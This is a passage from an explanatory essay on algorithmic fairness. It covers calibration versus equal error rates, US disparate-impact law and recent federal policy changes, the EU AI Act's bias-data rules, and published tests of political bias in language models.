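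### Predictions from other people's data

Hedden admits his example isn't realistic. Room membership has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't affect anybody's coin, whereas race affects both how people live and what an algorithm can learn about them.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept that Hedden's argument is valid but deny that it applies to most machine learning. We can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't test a borrower this way, so a bank has to rely on what happened to other borrowers. Hertweck thinks fairness might still require equal error rates when predictions about a person are based on other people.

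Fleisher answers by changing where the labels come from. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, the coins in each batch are all weighted the same way, and the labels record how earlier coins from the batch landed. The algorithm now predicts each flip from data about other coins, and it is no less fair than before. So relying on data about other cases doesn't by itself make equal error rates a requirement.

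Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which a perfectly calibrated algorithm predicts whether people will default on loans, and the borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random. Depending on who is in which room, the algorithm can violate all the other criteria. The borrowers may have suffered injustice earlier in life, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

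This counterexample is sound, but randomly assigned rooms tell us little about race. A random split of a large population gives both rooms nearly the same mix of risks, and therefore nearly the same error rates. Even with Hedden's 40 coins, the chance that a random split into two rooms of 20 would produce exactly his room A is about 1 in 138 billion, though milder differences between such small rooms would be common. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, which ProPublica found among thousands of defendants. Something about the defendants, the records or the software produced the gap, and whether it was unfair depends on which of these was the cause and how.

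For example, suppose each room has 10 coins with two heads and 10 with two tails. In room A, somebody has labeled every coin correctly. In room B, somebody has carelessly sorted the coins into two boxes, one with 8 two-headed and 2 two-tailed coins and the other with the reverse, and has recorded only each coin's box. The best available scores in room B are 0.8 for the first box and 0.2 for the second. These scores are calibrated, but the false positive rate is 20% in room B and zero in room A. People in room B could fairly complain that somebody took less care over their records, a difference that shows up in the error rates but not in calibration.

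### Error rates as evidence

Someone could defend equal error rates as a requirement of fairness by changing what counts as an error. A coin labeled 0.6 tends to land heads, even if it lands tails on a particular toss. If the algorithm is meant to identify the coins that tend to land heads, it makes no mistakes in either room, so its error rates are equal at zero. In bail decisions, whether a prediction was an error would then depend on whether the defendant was really high-risk at the time of the decision, whatever happened afterwards.

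Hedden's algorithm meets the revised standard, so it is no longer a counterexample. But the revised standard is much harder to check, because a court can count arrests but can't observe how dangerous somebody really was. ProPublica counted arrests, so we can't tell from its figures whether COMPAS meets the revised standard. The revision also doesn't always remove the conflict with calibration. If race carries information about risk that nothing else in the records supplies, calibrated scores have to use race.

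According to Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2021), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to unequal error rates when they imply that wrongly punishing someone, compared with wrongly letting someone off, matters more for one group than for another. Hedden notes that she treats an unequal ratio between the two error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, rather than unfairness in itself.

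For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. This difference is only weak evidence that the software was built to be more cautious about releasing Black defendants, because a single threshold tends to produce a higher ratio in any group with more high scores. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, even though the algorithm applies the same threshold in both. The ratio is most useful when the software is secret and nobody outside the company can check directly for a double standard.

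Hedden can accept all this. He thinks that breaking one of the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness, and that how strong this evidence is depends on what we know about the population, including how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Fleisher goes further and treats every statistical criterion, including calibration, only as potential evidence. On this account the criteria can conflict without creating a dilemma, because pieces of evidence can conflict even when the facts are consistent, though an analyst would still have to find out what produced the numbers.

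### Whether fairness requires calibration

The coin example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it gives little support for it, because the scores in the example are the true chances and so must be calibrated. Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that if a score corresponded to different risks in different groups, we would have to interpret it differently depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

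Loi and Heitz think this depends on how people use the scores. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that it leave one group worse off than another. In their first case, Ann and Bob choose films using scores that they read as the chance of enjoying each one. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true chance of enjoying a film is p, the expected value of watching it is

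p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so they should watch when p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If the service gives Bob a score of 0.6 for a film he has only a 30% chance of liking, he watches it and can expect to lose 0.4. Many such mistakes leave men worse off than women, so Loi and Heitz conclude that here a lack of calibration is discriminatory. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent it. Men and women might receive equally many bad recommendations, but if the men's films have a 10% chance of pleasing them and the women's have a 40% chance, each mistake costs a man 0.8 and a woman only 0.2.

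In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides on parole using the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The software sets different thresholds for men and women to equalize the error rates. Since the base rates differ, "high risk" then corresponds to a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only the harm of keeping people in prison who would not have reoffended. They conclude that the judge harms men and women equally on average, and so doesn't discriminate.

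That conclusion holds among prisoners who would not reoffend, but not among all prisoners. Suppose 50% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps in prison 20% of the men and 20% of the women who would not. That is 10 of every 100 men and 16 of every 100 women, so someone who compares all men with all women could say that women are worse off. The example therefore counts against calibration only if we have already decided which people to compare.

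Fleisher's counterexample is simpler. A city uses software to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap, and missing a house could poison a child, so the software gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead than white homeowners' houses with the same score, so the scores aren't calibrated between the groups, yet nobody has been treated unfairly. Hedden could answer that a 10 here is an instruction to treat the house rather than an estimate of risk, and that calibration is a standard for estimates. But many real scores are partly estimates and partly instructions.

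Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that when people hire without algorithms, we don't think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. In one example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of Black people have the outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of 35-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Calibration by race and age doesn't tell us which figure applies to Emily. She belongs to many groups, and each may give a different probability, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores for every group would solve it, but only a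 perfect algorithm can do that.

This is a good objection to the claim that we can learn from calibration what a particular person's score means. It is a weaker objection to Hedden's claim about unfairness because of group membership. If a bank refuses everyone with an 8 because it wants to avoid risks of 80% or more, Emily can complain that the scores overstate women's risk, but she has no similar complaint about her race. Hedden could require calibration for each trait that matters morally, but the statistics can't settle which traits those are, so someone would have to decide.

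### Weakening calibration

Someone who sees something right in both calibration and equal error rates could look for a weaker version of one that is compatible with the other. One candidate, Base Rate Tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this requirement is weaker than calibration but, except in trivial cases, still incompatible with equalized odds (equal false positive and false negative rates).

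The reason takes only a few lines. Let x and y again be the average scores of people with and without the outcome, and suppose both are the same in two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂. A group with base rate p has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, or y + p(x − y). The difference between the groups' average scores is therefore

(p₁ − p₂)(x − y)

Base Rate Tracking requires this to equal p₁ − p₂. If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1, so x is 1 and y is 0, and the algorithm is perfect.

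A still weaker criterion, called Spanning, avoids this result. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffends, for example, the algorithm can't give everyone in the group a score of 0.3 or more. Those scores would overstate the group's risk regardless of how the algorithm treats other groups.

Spanning and equalized odds both hold in the following case. Two groups have three people each. One person in the first group has the outcome, and two people in the second group have it. The algorithm gives 2/3 to everyone with the outcome and 1/3 to everyone without it. The average score for people with the outcome is therefore the same in both groups, as is the average for people without it, and the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 both lie within the range of scores. But these scores already separate the people with the outcome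 from the people without it, so replacing 2/3 with 1 and 1/3 with 0 would make the algorithm perfect.

The two criteria can also hold when an algorithm makes mistakes. Suppose two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/2, and the algorithm flags half of the people with the outcome in each group and nobody else. The error rates are then equal across the groups. Spanning also holds if we treat a flag as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, because every possible base rate lies between the two scores. For flags, though, Spanning requires only that a group with both outcomes contain at least one flagged and one unflagged person.

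Defenders of Spanning don't claim it is enough for fairness, and an algorithm that gave a few people 0 or 1 just to satisfy it might well break equalized odds. But Spanning lacks what made calibration attractive, because a judge who knows only that the scores satisfy Spanning can't tell how likely a defendant with a score of 0.7 is to reoffend. So the compromise would give ProPublica the equal error rates it wanted without giving Northpointe equally predictive scores for both races.

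### Fair predictions that are still biased

If Hedden is right, developers who keep their scores calibrated and let the error rates differ don't treat anyone unfairly merely by doing so. That removes a moral dilemma but doesn't make the algorithm unbiased by every standard. The coin algorithm's false positive rates still differ by 10 percentage points between the rooms. On Danks and London's definition, it is biased relative to the standard of equal false positive rates and unbiased relative to calibration, even though it is fair. Kelly could say that equal false positive rates are not a genuine norm for the coins, so the algorithm isn't biased in the pejorative sense.

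Hedden's argument is about predictions, which he distinguishes from the decisions people make with them. Fleisher describes a case by the philosopher Clinton Castro that shows why this distinction matters. A court uses a calibrated algorithm to find defendants at high risk of committing violence while on bail, and gives them vouchers for free anger-management counseling. Men have a higher false positive rate than women, so harmless men are more likely than harmless women to be offered counseling. If the court used the same predictions to refuse bail, harmless men would be more likely to go to jail. The moral importance of the difference in error rates therefore depends on how the court uses the predictions.

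When the decisions are unjust, Hedden would often keep the predictions and change something else. He compares this to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks it would be better to cut poor drivers' taxes than to exempt them from the charge. Similarly, a court could keep its risk scores and set different thresholds for different groups, or a government could address the disadvantages that produce the scores.

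This advice is hard for developers to follow if they have no power over courts or taxes. Hedden accepts that they can then have good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm even though its predictions are fair. They may therefore still face a hard choice between accurate predictions and less harmful ones, but they would be choosing what to do with a fair algorithm.

The argument is much weaker against Danks and London's own example, in which accuracy conflicts with a ban on using some trait. Hedden discusses such a case in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to be calibrated in both rooms is to use room membership. If a rule forbids this and the rooms hold equal numbers of people, the best single score to give everyone is 0.2, which is too high for room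 A and too low for room B.

Hedden allows that the conflict between calibration and blindness to group membership may be a real dilemma. If it isn't, he says, they can't both be requirements of fairness, and he would be inclined to give up blindness. Someone who thinks it is wrong to judge individual women by facts about women in general will make the opposite choice, and the coin example gives them no reason to change their mind. A legal ban on using group membership would also apply whether or not fairness requires blindness. The Los Angeles pension fund lost its case even though it was right that women live longer on average.

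Labeling the coins would end the conflict, because the algorithm could then be calibrated without using the room. Hedden thinks such conflicts are often a reason to collect more information, but acknowledges that it can't always be found.

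## Who chooses the standard: courts, governments and AI developers

A government that demands unbiased software, or an employer that promises it, has to decide which standard it means. American employers have to satisfy two legal standards at once, and a change that helps meet one can violate the other.

### Two legal standards in one hiring decision

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A claim under it can allege disparate treatment, which concerns the reason for a decision, or disparate impact, which concerns a rule's effects.

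The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful.

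Congress amended the law in 1991, and a disparate-impact case now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes a smaller disparity.

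Suppose 100 Greens and 100 Blues apply to a company whose software scores them without data on their group. The company interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, a total of 50 Greens and 30 Blues. It has treated everyone alike, but the results may still count as disparate impact.

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 30% to 50%, or 60%, so the company fails. It could change its procedure in several ways:

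| Change | Greens interviewed | Blues interviewed | Ratio | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 30 | 60% | Possible disparate impact |
| Lower the cutoff to 65 for Blues only | 50 | 40 | 80% | Disparate treatment |
| Lower the cutoff to 60 for everyone | 75 | 60 | 80% | 135 interviews instead of 80 |
| Remove a typing test from everyone's score | 45 | 36 | 80% | Depends on the company's reason |

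With the second procedure, a Blue who scores 67 gets an interview but a Green with the same score doesn't. If the groups are races or sexes, Title VII forbids using different cutoffs for them on employment tests.

Removing the typing test looks better, especially if the job involves no typing. But *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, the company can drop the test because typing is irrelevant, but not because too few Blues got interviews. Yet it may have noticed that typing was irrelevant only because it was investigating the ratio.

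New Haven's fire department faced a similar problem when white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results, partly from fear of a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit. The Court did allow employers to consider how a test would affect different groups while they are designing it. That distinction is harder to apply to software, because a developer who retrains a model after seeing its results is responding to those results while also designing a new model.

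Developers can also adjust the weights inside the model to raise a disadvantaged group's scores. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* warns that the size of the correction reflects the developers' own assumptions, which may introduce new biases.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If ten people from each group had applied and the company had interviewed five Greens and three Blues, it would have failed the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. If 98% of Greens and 90% of Blues got interviews, the company would pass with a ratio of 92%, but it would be rejecting Blues at five times the rate of Greens.

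### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones and reconsider existing court settlements. It also directs the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose such liability.

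Its main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into racial balancing. It describes the doctrine as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination in certain circumstances when groups have different outcomes. This overstates the law, because showing a disparity meets only the first of three steps. The point about incentives is stronger, because some employers will change who passes a test if that costs less than defending it. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common kind of study used to show that a test predicts job performance.

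An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies have since changed a lot of what they control:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money.
- The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
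- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported the vote.

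The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when it reported this. The EEOC expects that the withdrawal will not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went further than making enforcement a low priority. It concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional and proposed a narrower reading of Title VII. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well with less impact.

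Suppose the hiring software's scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with later job performance, and so explain 1% of the variance. On the narrower reading, the company could probably defend the software, since even a weak predictor is some help. The guidelines would require much stronger evidence. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the stricter approach, arguing in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

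The two sides disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel treats a disparity as evidence that can "smoke out" hidden intent. Burrows sees the doctrine as protecting qualified workers from unfair barriers, whether or not anyone intended them. The difference matters for software because a learning algorithm can find a proxy for race without anyone intending it to, and a test for intent will miss many of the disparities that result.

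*Griggs* supports Burrows's position, because the Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, since the company introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. It also cites later decisions in which the Court warned that unlimited disparate-impact liability could lead to quotas. These warnings support some limits on liability, but they don't show that the doctrine was only ever about intent.

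The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves. So a company with a 60% ratio faces less risk from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but it can still lose a private suit.

Fewer employers may know their ratios in future. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the demographic reports that private employers with at least 100 workers have filed for decades, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026).

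### Harmed compared with what

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Students enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardized tests, and those at more affluent schools need higher scores (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Asian American students are concentrated in the more affluent schools. A group of parents argues that the county designed this neutral-looking policy to admit fewer Asian American students.

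The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students' share of places was not lower than their share of applicants. The parents think this is the wrong comparison. Suppose Asian American students are 30% of applicants, and their share of places fell from 50% to 35% after the policy changed. Their share of places is still higher than their share of applicants, but lower than it was under the old policy. Another possible standard is that equal scores should bring equal chances, and neither comparison shows whether the policy meets it.

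The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect employment law.

### "Unbiased AI" as a condition of sale

The federal government has also set a standard for the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump issued in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan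 judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures, which breaches a standard of historical accuracy. A request for a picture of "a nurse" is harder to judge, because no fact determines the nurse's sex. A developer could have the model match the current share of women in nursing, draw men and women equally often, or always draw the more common sex. A model that meets any one of these standards could be biased by the other two.

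The neutrality principle combines a standard for results with a standard for intentions. A model that picked up a political slant from its training data might fail the standard for results even though its developer didn't intend the slant. This resembles the difference between disparate impact and disparate treatment. The order also lets developers meet the transparency part of the principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. A developer who openly built in a partisan judgment could therefore meet the standard for intentions even though the model wasn't neutral.

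Truthfulness and neutrality are compatible if neutrality means only that ideology shouldn't distort an answer. When a user asks whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election, the truthful answer is yes, and that answer isn't partisan merely because some partisans dislike it. But if neutrality means giving each party's view equal weight, the two conflict whenever the evidence clearly favors one side.

Truthfulness doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A model could answer every question about the minimum wage with true statements about lost jobs and never mention higher pay. Facts alone also can't decide whether abortion should be legal, so requiring truthfulness doesn't settle whether the model should give an opinion on it.

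In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". This makes the principle sound more even-handed, since a ban on dogma that names only one side's dogma can itself be called biased. However, the wording of the order hasn't changed.

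Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Sellers have to provide an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. The guidance suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics but doesn't set a passing score.

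Hickok (2026) objects that this lets sellers evaluate themselves and puts too little scrutiny on existing contracts. The guidance does tell agencies to revise existing contracts where practicable, and in any case before using an option to extend them. But without a common test, two sellers could both report that their models are unbiased and mean different things.

### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

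Nobody can calculate a ratio between groups without knowing who belongs to each one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses this problem, which American employers also face. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

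These requirements combine statistical standards with moral and legal ones, but they don't specify whether an algorithm should meet the standard of equal error rates, calibration or equal selection rates. Developers still have to choose, even if their data are perfectly representative.

EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and some other traits. Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes an exception when developers strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

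A European company could use this exception to discover that its software selects 50% of one ethnic group and 30% of another. It couldn't rely on the exception to give the groups different cutoffs, because the exception covers finding and fixing bias in the system, and discrimination law still applies to decisions about applicants. A developer might keep bias correction separate from those decisions with Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses a sensitive attribute to fit a model but not to distinguish between new applicants.

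In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the exception with a broader one that would also cover other AI systems and the organizations that use them. A company that bought its hiring software could then check it for bias as well. The Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

### Three standards for political bias

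Developers of language models have started to publish tests of political bias, and different tests assume different standards. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic ranged from liberal to conservative, and some used emotionally charged language. Another model graded each answer for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
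- covering one side of an issue more fully than others
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- intensifying the user's political slant
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, though, so this figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

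For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as arguments for each party's healthcare policy. It used a model to grade whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic separately measured refusals and how often the answers acknowledged opposing views.

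The main standard in Anthropic's test is equal treatment. OpenAI's test covers several standards, including the absence of personal opinion. Both companies used AI models as graders, so a political slant in the grader could affect the scores. Anthropic repeated part of its test with other graders, including GPT-5, and got similar results. That makes a slant unique to Claude less likely, but the graders could still share a slant.

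Independent researchers have often compared models with the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared how often models and people chose each answer to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The mismatch between the models and the US population was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

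*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested models with realistic writing requests instead of multiple-choice questions, which are not how most people use these models. It used 2.49 million requests on 212 political issues, with neutral, positive and negative versions of each issue. The models tested had similar slants, and on a subset of issues all of them were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'.

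Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) used users' judgments as the standard in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. About 10,000 Americans compared 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw many of the answers as slanted to the left. Their ratings measure whether answers seem slanted, not whether the models help both sides equally. An accurate answer may seem slanted to people who are wrong about the facts.

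A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one user argues for keeping the death penalty and another argues for abolishing it. The model answers each with "I agree with you" and three equally good arguments for that user's side. It passes a test of equal treatment, but both answers fail a test that forbids presenting an opinion as the model's own.

Now suppose that 55% of the public wants to keep the death penalty and 45% wants to abolish it. The table compares that model with two others:

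| The model's behavior | Equal treatment of both users | No opinion of its own | Match with public opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | Passes | Fails | Depends on who asks |
| Gives both sides and declines to choose | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Supports keeping it 55% of the time, whoever asks | Fails by 10 points | Fails | Passes |

However it is retrained, a model can't both express no opinion and match public opinion on a question about which most people have an opinion. Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth-seeking principle in the federal order. If one user asks how fraud decided the 2020 election and another asks why it didn't, two equally confident explanations would treat the users alike, but one of them would be false.

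### Law, affected people or developers

One argument for letting the law choose is that most people have no say over the software used to judge them. A job applicant can't negotiate with an employer about error rates. Laws are public, they apply equally to competing companies, and courts can enforce them. But a law may not set a single standard. Title VII contains two, which can place conflicting demands on an employer. The federal government also changed its view of what employers had to prove between 2024 and 2026, although Congress had not changed the statute.

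The people an algorithm affects have a different claim to choose the standard, because they live with its mistakes. A patient may know better than a developer whether a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The main difficulty is that they disagree, often because a standard that helps some of them hurts others. In Montgomery County, giving students from poorer schools a better chance at a limited number of places means giving other students a worse one. A vote would let the larger group choose the standard for judging how the smaller group is treated. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid that, but it could leave the county with no standard. The same problem arises for the view that public demands need a justification nobody could reasonably reject.

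Developers know the most about their systems, and they can choose different standards for different uses. A model used to write campaign speeches should produce one-sided arguments when asked, but one used to answer questions for a tax agency shouldn't. If developers publish their standards and tests, other people can repeat the tests and criticize the choice of standard. The federal rules for language models rely heavily on this kind of disclosure.

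Developers who choose their own standard can pick tests that their products pass. Publishing the tests makes this easier to notice, but that helps only people who can go elsewhere. A federal agency can buy another company's model if it dislikes one developer's definition of neutrality, while a job applicant usually has to accept the employer's definition of fairness or give up the job.
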